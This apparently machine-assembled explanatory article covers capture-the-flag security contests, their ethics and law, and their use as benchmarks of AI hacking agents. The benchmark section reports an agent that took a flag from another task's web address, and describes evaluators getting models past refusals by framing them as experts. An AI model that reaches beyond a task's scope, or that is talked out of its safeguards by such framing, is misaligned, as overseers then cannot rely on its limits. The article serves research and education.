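# Capture-the-flag competitions as an ethical basis for security education and for testing AI attackers

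## What is a capture-the-flag competition, and how is one turned into a test of AI?

A capture-the-flag competition (CTF) is a computer security exercise in which players attack systems the organisers built for the purpose. Each system holds a flag, a secret string of text that players should be able to obtain only by solving the problem, and they submit it to prove they succeeded. The name comes from the outdoor game. Hobbyists play CTFs for sport, schools and universities teach with them, and employers use them to find recruits.

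Since 2023 researchers have also used the same tasks to test AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that acts over many steps towards a goal. Researchers give the agent the tasks and count the flags it finds. This is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, and developers often run such tests with the model's safeguards against misuse switched off.

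### The two main formats

Most contests today follow the Jeopardy format, as Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) found in *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The organisers set separate puzzles, each with its own flag, and teams attempt them in more or less any order. A puzzle consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both. The usual categories are web (attacking a website), "pwn" (taking control of a running program), reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography, forensics and miscellaneous.

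Flags follow a published pattern, typically the contest's name followed by text in curly brackets, so players can recognise a flag and software can check it without a judge. Some organisers fill the brackets with random characters. Others use a joke about the solution, which is more fun but lets a player who has recovered half the flag guess the rest. The points for a puzzle either reflect the organisers' estimate of its difficulty or fall as more teams solve it. Many contests also reward "first blood", which means being the first team to solve a puzzle.

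In an attack-defence CTF, every team receives a copy of the same server, which runs flawed programs. Each team has to find the flaws, repair its own copy and exploit its opponents' copies. *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers keep the game fair. A program called the scorebot connects to each team's services, plants new flags in them and checks that they still work, so a team cannot protect itself by switching a service off. The scorebot disguises its traffic as that of other teams, because a team that could recognise it would block everyone else. The flags change during the game, which lets the organisers tell separate thefts apart.

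Vigna and colleagues argue that only this interactive kind should be called capture-the-flag, and they liken Jeopardy puzzles to a take-home test. Yet by their own count in 2014, only 8 of the top 50 capture-the-flag contests on the listing site CTFtime were interactive, because a live game is much harder to build and run. A live game also carries more risk. Organisers put the players on a private network to contain the attacks, but Janse van Rensburg and Baker warn that players must still take care to attack only targets within the scope, meaning the systems the rules allow them to attack and the methods they may use.

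A cyber range is similar to both formats but larger. It is a simulated network of several machines on which people can practise or test a longer attack. A Jeopardy puzzle usually isolates one skill, while an attacker on a range may have to break into one machine, find a password there and use it to reach the next.

### One challenge from task text to flag

Suppose a contest includes a web puzzle called Night Bakery, worth 100 points. The task text reads: "The baker filed the secret recipe as the very first order. You are only a customer. Can you read it?" Players get the address of a small online shop and a copy of its source code.

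A player opens an account, orders a loaf and looks at the receipt. The address of the receipt page ends in the order number, 4012. In the source code, the player finds that the program checks whether the visitor has logged in before displaying a receipt, but not whether the order belongs to that visitor. The player requests order number 1, and the receipt opens with bakery{ask_whose_order_it_is} where the list of cakes should be. The player pastes this string into the contest's scoring page, which compares it with the stored answer and awards the team 100 points.

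The copy of the code that players download contains only a dummy flag, so they have to use the flaw against the running shop to win the points. Real shops have made the same mistake, and the same request there would expose a stranger's purchases. Authorisation, the permission of the system's owner, distinguishes a legal security test from a computer crime. In a CTF, the organisers own the target and have invited the attack.

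### A short history

The best-known contest takes place at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. It began at the fourth convention, in 1996, according to InfoconDB's abstract for *The Last CTF Talk You'll Ever Need* (2017), a panel of former organisers. The early games resembled war games more than puzzles. Order of the Overflow, a group that later ran the contest, also credits DEF CON with introducing the Jeopardy-style board and the qualifying round, though as an organiser it is hardly a neutral source.

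Universities soon took up the idea. The University of California, Santa Barbara, started its international contest, the iCTF, in 2003 with 7 teams, and by 2013 it had 123. Teams played over the internet, with a new theme each year, such as a hillbilly bank or a spam museum. Vigna and colleagues, who ran it, thought that students learned more in the months of preparation than in the few hours of play.

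Practice platforms then made the puzzles available outside the big events. Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF for high-school students, many of whom have never seen a command line. Hack The Box, a commercial platform, offers practice targets and holds its own contests at a more professional level. Both later supplied tasks for AI benchmarks.

Automated systems competed in CTF-style contests before language models did. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, wanted software that could find and repair flaws without human help, so it modelled a tournament for such software on the CTF. The tournament began with over 100 teams, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page. Seven systems reached the final on 4 August 2016 and played 96 rounds for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to Lunge Technology's archive of the match, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Mayhem, a system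 from the Carnegie Mellon spin-off ForAllSecure, won the final and $2 million, as Tkacik reports in *CMU Spinoff Wins $2 Million in Cyber Attack Challenge*.

Mayhem then became the first machine invited to the human tournament at DEF CON (DARPA, 2016). It came last, though at times it was ahead of some human teams. Systems of that generation relied on program analysis. They fed a program vast numbers of unusual inputs or reasoned formally about its possible paths, but they could not read a task text such as the one about a baker and a recipe.

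### How a challenge becomes a benchmark

A language model can read that text but cannot act on it until someone builds an environment where it can do so. The Night Bakery puzzle would go through roughly these steps.

The builders first package the puzzle in containers, usually with a program called Docker. A container is a bundle of software that runs the same way on any computer and is isolated from the rest of the machine. One container would hold the shop with the real flag. A second would serve as the attacker's computer, with the source code, the dummy flag and a set of security tools. The two would share a small private network.

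Packaging old challenges takes care because they can stop working as software versions change and files go missing. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues began with 568 challenges for *NYU CTF Bench* and had confirmed 200 as still solvable when they published. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) wrote a solution script for every task in *Cybench* and run these scripts automatically to check that each task can still be solved.

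The next part is the prompt, the text that the model receives at the start. Shao and colleagues' version opens with "You are a skilled cybersecurity professional and a top CTF player" and then gives the flag format, the puzzle's category, name, points and description, and the list of files. The data file that supplies these details also holds the true flag, in a field that the model never sees. Zhang and colleagues met refusals with their first prompts, but these became rare after they told the model that it was an expert doing a cybersecurity challenge.

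The model then works in a loop, using software called a scaffold that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Zhang and colleagues split each turn of the loop into three steps: act, execute and update. First, the model uses its memory to produce a response and a command. The scaffold then runs the command in the attacker's container and adds the response and the command's output to the memory for the next turn. Their scaffold kept only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges, and it required the model to write a reflection, a plan and a line of reasoning before every command.

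In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues show a run in which an agent looked for a text file inside a disk image. It took six actions. The agent unpacked the image, checked that a forensics toolkit was present, listed the disk's partitions, searched them for the file's name, extracted the contents and submitted the flag.

The builders set limits so that each run ends. Yang and colleagues allowed 10 turns per task. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 and capped the length of the model's input and output at each turn. Shao and colleagues gave each model 48 hours, as in the contests their tasks came from, and a tool for giving up. Giving up accounted for 38% of GPT-4's failures.

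Scoring is easy because a program only has to compare the submitted string with the stored flag and record 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The solve rate is the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted. Because the flag alone gives no credit for partial progress, Zhang and colleagues also broke their tasks into subtasks with their own answers, such as the name of the file that contains the flaw.

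An agent's solve rate depends heavily on how many tries it gets. Many evaluators report "pass@k", which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A task that an agent solves one time in ten therefore has about a 65% chance of counting as solved under pass@10. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 picoCTF tasks when given one attempt at each, and 53 when given ten, with nothing else changed.

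### Three benchmarks and their early scores

A mainly Princeton group released InterCode-CTF in 2023 to find out whether language models could put their coding skills to malicious use. It builds on *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), a general framework for testing models on interactive programming. In six hours, two of the researchers turned puzzles from picoCTF into 100 tasks. They solved each puzzle on the website, rebuilt it in a container and solved it again there.

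NYU CTF Bench followed in 2024. Its 200 challenges come from the yearly contests of CSAW, New York University's cybersecurity event, whose preliminary round draws more than 3,000 students and professionals. Shao and colleagues wanted a larger public collection and a fully automatic way of running it that included tools for taking compiled programs apart.

For Cybench, also in 2024, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 professional-level tasks from four contests (SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF, HKCERT and one run by Hack The Box). One of their stated purposes was to give policymakers evidence about what such agents can do. The tasks all date from 2022 to 2024. Using recent tasks lowers the risk of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. This is a real worry with CTFs because players like to publish write-ups explaining how they solved a challenge.

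| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Tasks | Level | Best early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | picoCTF | 100 | High school | GPT-4 solved 40 |
| NYU CTF Bench | CSAW contests, 2017–2023 | 200 | University | GPT-4 solved under 10% in every category |
| Cybench | Four contests, 2022–2024 | 40 | Professional | Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 (17.5%) |

These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024. On InterCode-CTF, GPT-4 solved 20 of the 33 general-skills tasks but none of the four that required an attack on a compiled program. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the command with small changes. Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on the 2022 CSAW final, above the human median of 1,321, but no model scored any points on the 2023 final. On Cybench, no model working without subtasks solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken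 the fastest team 24 hours and 54 minutes.

Turtayev and colleagues list later results on InterCode-CTF. Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 tasks for its Gemini 1.0 model, a group with a more elaborate scaffold reached 72 of 100, and in December 2024 Turtayev and colleagues reached 81 of 85, or 95%. They used models that anyone could rent, more turns, a better stocked container, a planning step and up to five attempts per task. The totals differ because both they and DeepMind left out tasks that no longer worked or that their set-up could not support. Even so, the rise from 40% to 95% in little over a year, much of it from changes to the set-up around the model, suggests that the models were more capable than the first scores indicated. It also saturated the benchmark, meaning that the best models solve nearly every task and the test no longer separates them.

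Two models can also get the same score without performing equally well, if one had more attempts at each task. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety assessment of an open-weight coding model, the comparison model Llama 4 Maverick solved 7 of the 40 Cybench tasks with ten attempts at each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved the same number in 2024 with one attempt at each.

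Researchers still use all three sets. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* trained agents on runs from a collection of 658 packaged challenges, which raised their scores on the three sets by up to 11.6 percentage points. Newer benchmarks keep the basic design and refine the scoring. For example, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gives partial credit for progress towards a flag.

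### Why evaluators liked the format

Success in a capture-the-flag challenge is easy to check because an agent either returns the string or does not. An expert has to grade an essay on network security, and a multiple-choice test measures what a model knows more than what it can do. Trail of Bits' *Capture the Flag* guide, which the security company wrote for human players, had already praised the contests for packing professional work into a short exercise that is "objectively measurable". It is harder to determine what capturing a flag proves about skill.

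CTFs were also cheap to use as tests, because volunteers' time and sponsors' money had already gone into creating the puzzles, and organisers often gave them away with solutions. Running the tests was quick too. GPT-4 got through its 10 turns on an InterCode-CTF task within 30 seconds, while the researchers had needed 3.5 minutes on average to solve one.

Contest records also provide a measure of human performance, though their quality varies. The 3.5 minutes come from two people who knew the field. The points on CSAW tasks are the organisers' guesses, made before anyone had played. Zhang and colleagues used a firmer measure, the time the first team took to solve each task in the contest, and it closely tracked the agents' results. But this time reflects only the fastest team among those that entered, so 50 minutes in one contest is hard to compare with 50 minutes in another.

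The last attraction was that nobody gets hurt. The target is a practice system whose owner wants it attacked, and a damaged container takes seconds to replace. Yang and colleagues called containers crucial because some commands an agent might try could do irreversible damage on a real computer.

The early containers were not sealed, however. Shao and colleagues told their models that they could install new software as they worked, and Zhang and colleagues gave some agents web search. Turtayev and colleagues found a run in which an agent working on one picoCTF task used a website address from another task and returned the flag it found there.

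## Why is it widely accepted to teach attack skills through CTFs?

Computer security teachers argued over whether students should learn to attack computers long before anyone worried about what an AI agent might reach from inside a container. The debate was most intense in 2003, when it was about viruses rather than capture-the-flag competitions.

### A virus-writing course in Calgary

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course called Computer Viruses and Malware, in which students would write malicious software, including viruses, worms (which spread across networks unaided) and Trojan horses (which pose as something harmless). John Aycock, the computer scientist behind the course, argued that a professional who hopes to stop viruses should be able to write one. *School without thought* (2003), published in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin, quoted this with scorn and advised the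 industry to brace itself.

Two associations of antivirus professionals issued a joint statement against the course, as Fisher reported in *Virus-Writing Course Stirs Controversy* (2003). They said that anyone who wanted to study viruses could take apart the many already in circulation, and that a program could demonstrate how an infection gets in without containing the code that makes it spread. Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that none of his colleagues had needed to write a virus to stop one. With 80,000 viruses in existence, he saw no reason to risk another escaping from a university. His chief executive, Jan Hruska, said in a statement carried by IT World Canada that people who had written viruses need not apply for a job at Sophos.

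A well-built laboratory can address the fear that a virus will escape, but it doesn't settle whether writing one teaches anything useful or whether having written one should count against a person. Fisher found one defender of the course, a research manager named Doug Dagworthy, who replied that real virus writers already had all the tools they needed and that the critics were assuming the students were malicious.

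Calgary went ahead with the course that autumn. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes the precautions, which assumed that no technical barrier could stop a person who decided to work somewhere else. The class spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before anyone entered the laboratory. Students signed an agreement drafted by the university's lawyers, and those who preferred not to could switch to another course without penalty. The laboratory was a brick-walled room with two cameras and no outside network connection. Students could not take phones, disks or memory sticks past a line of bright tape on the floor. They worked in pairs, and both partners had to type their passwords to log in, so misuse would have taken two people. Every malicious program had to contain a mechanism that stopped it from running outside the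 laboratory or after December 2003.

Aycock and Barker borrowed much of this from the rules for biological laboratories. They admitted that they had no sure way of quickly reaching the right people at antivirus companies if something escaped, and that they had not measured whether the non-technical safeguards worked.

Two years later Calgary added a course on writing spam and spyware, and the response was warmer, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. The chief executive of SurfControl, which sold filtering software, said he would rather hire an engineer who had already learned how spam and spyware work. Hruska, who had much the same commercial interests, had drawn the opposite conclusion.

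### The classroom problem

Some teachers were more worried about the class than about the virus that the antivirus companies feared. In *Is it Safe?*, Logan and Clarkson (2004) pointed out that students could break a university's network rules by using ordinary course tools, such as password crackers and programs that record keystrokes. They wanted departments to isolate the students and control what happened in class.

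Logan and Clarkson returned to the subject in *Teaching students to hack* (2005). Hartley (2015), in *Ethical Hacking Pedagogy*, quotes their warning that attack training without legal and ethical grounding risks "training future security professional and hackers side-by-side". But they did not want universities to stop teaching attack skills. They compared a hacker's skills to an auditor's, since both look for flaws in a system, and recommended that each course have its own acceptable-use policy. The university's general policy was not enough because most students did not know what was in it. Hynninen, in *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, gives this finding as Logan and Clarkson's reason for keeping attack practice under supervision.

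### Why defenders study attacks

Several of the firmest replies came from the US Military Academy at West Point. In *Hacking Competitions and Their Untapped Potential for Security Education*, Conti, Babbitt and Nelson (2011) argued that students who learn to look for unintended uses of technology are better prepared to deter and resist attacks. They wanted every rigorous security programme to include CTFs. They called hacking contests "edgy, dual-use activities", meaning that the same skills serve attackers and defenders, and accepted that an occasional student would misuse those skills. They judged that the learning "far outweigh[s] the risks", but gave no figures for either. One contest they offered as a model had players alter malware samples until antivirus programs no longer recognised them, much the same thing Calgary's critics had objected to eight years earlier.

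To find out what attack training adds, *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (Kranch, 2019) checked which of 116 core concepts from published curriculum standards are covered in attack-oriented and defence-oriented courses. Both kinds of course taught 97 of the concepts. Another 13 appeared only in defence courses and 6 only in attack courses, so attack courses covered slightly fewer concepts overall.

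Kranch's case therefore depends on attitude and motivation. Engineers learn to think about how to make things work, but security specialists must also think about how to make them fail, and Kranch holds that this habit comes only from practice. Kranch also argues that attacking motivates beginners more than defending does. A defender in an exercise succeeds when nothing happens, and a professional opponent usually prevents that, whereas a beginner who finally breaks into one weak service can enjoy the success. This is a reasonable explanation of why students like CTFs, but Kranch relied on syllabuses, course materials and earlier research on motivation, and did not compare graduates' later work.

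A more philosophical argument came from Germany, where two universities had taught attack courses since the 2000s. In *Is Teaching Hacking in Academia Ethical?*, Gröbert, Kornau and Pimenidis argue that nobody can prove a real computer system secure, because every proof simplifies something about the hardware or its users, and an attacker may exploit what the proof left out. A successful attack does prove that a system is insecure, so they conclude that people who judge the security of real systems have to know how to attack them.

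This is a strong argument for training some attackers, but it does not show that whole classes of undergraduates should be trained. To defend that, Gröbert and colleagues use the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, suggesting that students, being brighter than average, will mostly reach a stage at which they act from a sense of justice. This argument is weak because intelligence does not guarantee restraint, and they have no data on their own students' conduct. The case also rests on the claim that trained attackers make better defenders, which they acknowledge "still waits for empirical proof".

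### What makes a CTF acceptable

None of these arguments justifies attacking somebody else's computer. A CTF is acceptable because its attacks take place under conditions that guard against different harms.

The system's owner has to consent before the attack, because consent protects the owner's right to decide who enters the system. Gröbert and colleagues recount that lecturers at RWTH Aachen University picked a good-humoured acquaintance each year and had students write to this person while posing as the course's teacher. Even if the lecturers meant well, the target had no chance to consent, because they learned of the exercise only at the debriefing. Conti and colleagues suggest teaching the same lesson by having students compete to write the most convincing fraudulent email without ever sending it.

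Invented targets protect people who have not consented to an attack. The owner of a real shop can invite an attack on its website but cannot consent for the customers whose order records an attacker might see. The imaginary Night Bakery has no customers, so a player who reads every order in its database learns nothing about any real person.

Isolating the exercise on separate networks and disposable machines keeps accidents from affecting other systems. Even a well-meaning student may mistype an address, and a self-copying program may behave in a way its author did not foresee.

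A competition's scope defines which systems players may attack. Without it, a player might reasonably assume that the scoring website, other teams' laptops or the hosting company's equipment were part of the game. A clear scope also makes it possible to identify when a player has broken the rules.

Players should also be identifiable and accountable, which deters misuse and helps organisers trace damage. Calgary used card keys, cameras and joint passwords for this. Many open online contests require only a nickname and an email address, so they rely far more on consent and isolation.

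Finally, the skills should serve defence. Radford University's *Student Agreement Form* makes this a duty for students, who may examine only special course accounts, must report any weakness to the instructor at once and may tell nobody else. A CTF puzzle has no equivalent duty, because its target is fictional and needs no repair. The benefit comes later, if the player recognises the same mistake in real software and helps to fix it, but organisers cannot check whether this happens.

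### Authorisation in law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. It also makes it a separate offence to deliberately damage a computer by sending it programs or commands. The Act applies to practically any computer connected to the internet.

Under the UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer perform a function with the intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution need not prove damage, theft, or even that the attempt succeeded. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access of that kind nor has consent from someone who does. A contest's organisers can therefore consent to attacks on their own server, but not to attacks on the university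 network that carries the traffic.

A CTF player who attacks the scoring site breaks the rules of the contest, but the rules alone may not settle whether this is also a US federal crime. The US Supreme Court came close to this question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a number plate in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. It likened the test to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a written rule can close the gate or whether that takes a technical barrier, such as a password.

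Teachers supply knowledge and do not enter anyone's system, so they face a different legal question. After Abertay University in Scotland announced a degree in ethical hacking in 2006, Ramasastry (2006) argued in *Is it Legal to Teach a Course on Computer Hacking?* that the constitutional protection of free speech would generally cover such a degree in the United States. A teacher could still be liable for aiding a crime, but normally only if they knew about the crime and intended to help. Ramasastry gives the example of a publisher of a manual for contract killers, which admitted in court that it had intended criminals to use the book and later paid several million dollars to the families of three murder victims. In Britain, toolmakers face a further risk because the Computer Misuse Act also forbids supplying a program in the belief that someone is likely to use it for an offence.

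### The same request in four settings

The Night Bakery player changed the order number in a web address, and whether this technique is legitimate depends on the setting. A penetration test is an attack that an organisation hires specialists to carry out on its own systems. A bug bounty is a company's standing invitation to anyone to look for flaws within published limits, and the company may pay for what they report.

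| Setting | Who gives permission | What the visitor may attack | What becomes of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | The organisers, who built the shop | The shop, during the contest | It earns points |
| Penetration test | The shop's owner, by contract with one firm | The systems and dates in the contract | The firm reports it to the owner |
| Bug bounty | The shop's owner, to anyone who accepts the terms | The systems in the published offer | The finder reports it and may receive payment |
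| Unauthorised intrusion | Nobody | Nothing | The intruder decides |

Penetration tests and bug bounties involve real customers, so their terms usually require testers to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists. A professional who opens order number 1 and finds that it belongs to a stranger records this and does not open order number 2. CTF players have no such reason to stop, and may learn to keep going until they find the flag.

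One American case involved almost exactly the bakery's flaw, which would be worth a few points in a beginners' contest. In 2010 an associate of Andrew Auernheimer found that an AT&T website would reveal a customer's email address to anyone who entered the right serial number in the web address. A script tried numbers in bulk and collected about 114,000 email addresses, which Auernheimer passed to a journalist. A jury convicted him in 2012, and he was sentenced to 41 months in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it never ruled on whether changing the number was unauthorised access.

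### Two sets of competition rules

The rules of picoCTF show how organisers put the conditions into practice. A team cheats if it attacks the scoring server, another team or any machine that the organisers have not designated as a target. Flooding a machine with traffic counts as an attack, as does breaking into it. Teams may not share flags or ask outsiders to solve a puzzle for them, but they may use tools from the internet, and the organisers encourage inventive solutions.

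Defensive contests have different rules about who may attack. According to Kranch, student teams in the large American cyber defence exercises protect a network against professional attackers and may not attack one another.

In both kinds of contest the organisers make the ethical decisions before the players arrive, so a student can finish dozens of puzzles without having to consider whose computer they are attacking. Pike (2013), in *The "Ethics" of Teaching Ethical Hacking*, notes a similar gap in university courses, where teachers tell students when they may share code or systems and seldom ask them to work it out.

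The Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition tries to close that gap. In the DEF CON talk *Teaching Consulting Pentesting and Ethics*, its organisers stress that it has no flags and so is not a CTF. Teams of six students test an invented company with employees, emails and custom software. Each team gets its own copy, so nobody can spoil another team's target. The organisers spend about $20,000 on cloud computing in one weekend of regional rounds. They play the company's staff and say little about the scope, leaving the students to establish it as a consultant would with a client. The score depends on a written report, so a team gets no credit for a break-in it cannot explain. The organisers say some students have made mistakes that would get them fired on the spot in a real job, and some teams have planted false leads for their rivals.

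An ordinary CTF could borrow some of this. In *Integrating Ethical Sensemaking into Cybersecurity*, Schoenherr, Thomson and Pyke propose flags whose value depends on the conduct they require, storylines in which an attack hurts bystanders, and a debriefing about what players noticed. In one of their examples, a player must decide whether to strike back at a computer that is attacking the network, though its owner has probably just downloaded the wrong program. They do not test the proposal on students.

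### Do the skills carry over into crime?

Even when an exercise is isolated, students can use the attack skills they learn in it elsewhere. Trabelsi (2011) describes an apparent example in *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks*. Students practised ARP poisoning, in which one machine on a local network poses as another to intercept its traffic. Each time they practised it in an isolated laboratory, the number of such attacks from students' laptops on the university's own network rose considerably.

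Hartley reports that in an anonymous questionnaire by Trabelsi, 88% of the students said they had tried to eavesdrop on the university network and 70% said they had tried to hack into teachers' computers. In a later survey, 85% had repeated a laboratory attack outside the laboratory, though 89% said they had meant no harm. In *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016), Trabelsi and McCoey concluded that teaching attack skills carries a potentially high risk of inappropriate and illegal behaviour. They still recommended it, alongside defensive exercises and with steps to reduce the risk.

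These are the most troubling figures in the debate, and the network logs match what students reported in the questionnaires. But the figures come from one teacher's courses, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many students would have probed the network anyway. The laboratory exercises also taught a technique that works on many ordinary local networks, whereas a CTF player more often learns the solution to a one-off puzzle and a general skill that takes more work to apply. Most of the misuse looks like curiosity, but harmless intent is no defence to unauthorised access.

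Hynninen is more sceptical about the danger and calls the claim that hacking courses produce criminals mostly anecdotal. In 110 written reflections from four years of a largely attack-based course, 82 students described defensive skills or knowledge and 54 described offensive ones; some described both. Most explained what they had learned in ethically sound terms. However, they were writing for their teacher and for course credit. Their reflections show that they know what they ought to say, but are weaker evidence of how students behave than Trabelsi's logs, which recorded students' actions.

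The UK National Crime Agency's report *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on interviews with offenders and with young people on the fringes of offending. The average age of suspects in the agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015 was 17. Many had started on websites about cheating in video games, rather than in a classroom, and moved on to criminal forums, where they found ready-made tools and people who admired them. Money mattered less to them than the challenge and the respect of their peers.

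A CTF offers the same two rewards legally. Pike interviewed 206 security professionals about how to keep students out of trouble, and the most common suggestions were a good peer group, competitions, recognition and a steady supply of harder problems. At least 80 people named each of these. Pike then searched the literature for direct evidence that competitions improve ethical conduct and found none. The support is indirect, in that competitions introduce students to employers and to a career they would lose if convicted.

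Diversion programmes are based on the same theory. In Britain, the police scheme Cyber Choices warns young people about the law and shows them legal ways to use their skills. The Dutch scheme Hack_Right gives young first offenders training and a mentor, often at a security company. Both schemes are plausible, but Hack_Right has handled few cases, and its early evaluations described how it worked but could not show whether it reduced reoffending.

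The evidence is better for simply telling young people what is illegal. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier and colleagues at the University of Cambridge studied a National Crime Agency campaign against websites that knock a victim offline for a fee. The agency bought search advertisements warning young users in Britain that such attacks are a crime. While the advertisements ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing, but those on American targets kept rising. This fits a survey that Pike cites, in which hackers understood the penalties for illegal hacking and college students did not. It also suggests that Calgary's hours on the law are worthwhile.

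### Evidence and custom

Acceptance is best supported for the exercise itself. If the owner has agreed, the data are invented and the network is sealed, the attack wrongs nobody, and establishing this doesn't require a survey of students. Acceptance of what students may do afterwards is less well supported. Trabelsi's data, the best on misuse, are a reason not to be complacent, and the hope that contests keep young people out of crime is supported more by theory than by results.

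Teaching attack skills through CTFs is now accepted by custom. All 206 professionals Pike asked thought universities should teach ethical hacking, but he met them at security conferences, some of which included talks promoting competitions. By 2017 the main computing societies' joint curriculum guidelines, in a passage Kranch quotes, described studying attack techniques as often a good way to build defensive skill. Government agencies also run contests, and a teacher today doesn't need a brick-walled room or a lawyer's agreement to justify setting a CTF.

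In 2006, Ramasastry proposed that a university that teaches hacking should check from time to time what has become of its graduates, and consider closing the course if they turn up on lists of wanted criminals. Neither Conti and colleagues nor Kranch reports any such follow-up.

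## What do students learn from CTFs, and does that change when AI can solve them?

Teachers have rarely tracked their graduates, but some have measured students' performance during the course. Most of these studies are small, and several record whether students enjoyed a contest rather than whether they could do anything new afterward.

### Marks, flags and enjoyment

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) is one of the more careful studies. It followed 37 of the 120 students in an introductory security course at a university in Singapore in 2018. Their homework included two Jeopardy-style CTFs with a total of 23 challenges. Each CTF stayed open for almost a month, and together they counted for a quarter of the final grade.

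Vykopal and colleagues compared the students' points with their other marks using rank correlation, where 1 means two scores put the students in the same order and 0 means the scores are unrelated. Points for the required challenges had a correlation of only 0.31 with exam marks. At least half the students had full marks on those challenges, so the points did little to separate students. When the researchers added the optional bonus challenges, the correlation rose to 0.49. Students who submitted more wrong flags tended to do worse in the midterm test (−0.47).

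These correlations don't show that students learned anything from the CTF, because able students may do well at both. Testing that requires a comparison with another way of teaching the same material. *Hybrid Capture the Flag platform for cybersecurity education*, by Askarov, Mukhanov and colleagues, summarises a 2022 study in which Cole made such a comparison. Students in an introductory class found CTF-style exercises more engaging than traditional ones and did about as well in the exam. The paper also cites Schafeitel-Tähtinen and Lazarov, who surveyed students in Finland and Czechia before and after a CTF in 2025. Knowledge, practical skills, confidence and interest rose among both beginners and experienced students. These gains are encouraging, but students usually know more after any exercise, so Cole's more modest result is more useful to a teacher choosing between CTFs and traditional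 exercises.

There is plenty of evidence that students like CTFs, but it is selective. In Singapore, 13 of the 16 students who answered a final survey said they would choose CTFs over normal homework, but the other 21 participants did not reply and may have liked the contests less. One of the two who preferred normal homework felt he had not learned much.

Askarov and colleagues ran a seven-hour contest in Kazakhstan for 36 school pupils, undergraduates and professionals in 12 teams. They call it a hybrid because it mixed attack with defence, although the teams did not attack one another. Participants rated it highly, and 80% of those who answered the survey thought the difficulty was about right. The organisers did not test participants' skills before or after the contest, but plan to do so in future.

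A grant from Boeing paid for three consecutive years of CTF training and final competitions at the University of Genoa, first as an informal activity and then as part of a computer security class. In *Capture the Flag competitions for Higher Education*, the teachers describe their experience to help other instructors do the same. It is a good sign that the programme lasted and became part of the curriculum, but a department deciding what to drop to make room for a CTF would need a comparison like Cole's.

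### Copied flags

Some of the Singapore students had not earned their flags. Vykopal and colleagues searched the logs for signs of copying and found pairs of students who had submitted the same flag within minutes of each other, although they had almost a month to submit it. Six students had solved challenges without downloading the required files. In eight cases a student had entered the flag for one challenge under another, and two of those flags belonged to challenges the student had not yet unlocked. Seven solutions took between 9 and 53 seconds on a challenge that the researchers thought would take an expert at least 75 seconds.

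When the instructors questioned the suspects about the second assignment, three confessed to using other students' flags. Others said they had discussed the approach as a group and then solved the challenge separately, which would also explain why their flags were submitted close together. The instructors had not explained clearly enough where discussion ended and cheating began, and Vykopal and colleagues advise teachers to do so before the game starts.

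A flag is easy to copy because it is short and usually the same for everyone. One student in the survey said normal homework is a little harder to copy. Burket and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2015 by giving each player a slightly different puzzle with its own flag, but 14% of the teams in their trial still submitted at least one flag that was not theirs. The same year, Chothia and Novakovic found that the flags students captured closely matched their marks for written answers about the same challenges, though they warned that marking flags alone could encourage copying. A flag can therefore be decent evidence of understanding if the student found it without help. Unique flags make it harder to get that help from a classmate, but an AI agent can solve each student's version.

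### What the contests leave out

What students practise also depends on the format. *CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) compares attack contests, defence contests, Jeopardy contests and wargames, which are practice systems that players explore with no time limit. Attack contests reward efficiency because an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders learn to be thorough because they have to close every way in. Jeopardy puzzles cover many topics and can run in a web browser, but they present each flaw without the system around it. Wargames include more of that system and let players use one flaw to reach the next, but players need more skill from the start.

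Lyu and colleagues recommend combining all four formats. They based this on reading about the formats and looking at the platforms, and did not measure any learners, so their comparison is a guide to what students can practise in each format rather than what they learn from it.

According to Askarov and colleagues, most collections of challenges also favour attack and neglect the daily work of defenders, such as watching logs and responding to incidents. They add that surveys of CTF content have found less attention to human and organisational matters, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and security culture. One of their own challenges was meant to address this gap with an AI-driven gate guard that revealed a secret only to players who worked out the right sequence of military commands. This let students practise manipulation without deceiving a real person,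 which the lecturers at Aachen had not managed.

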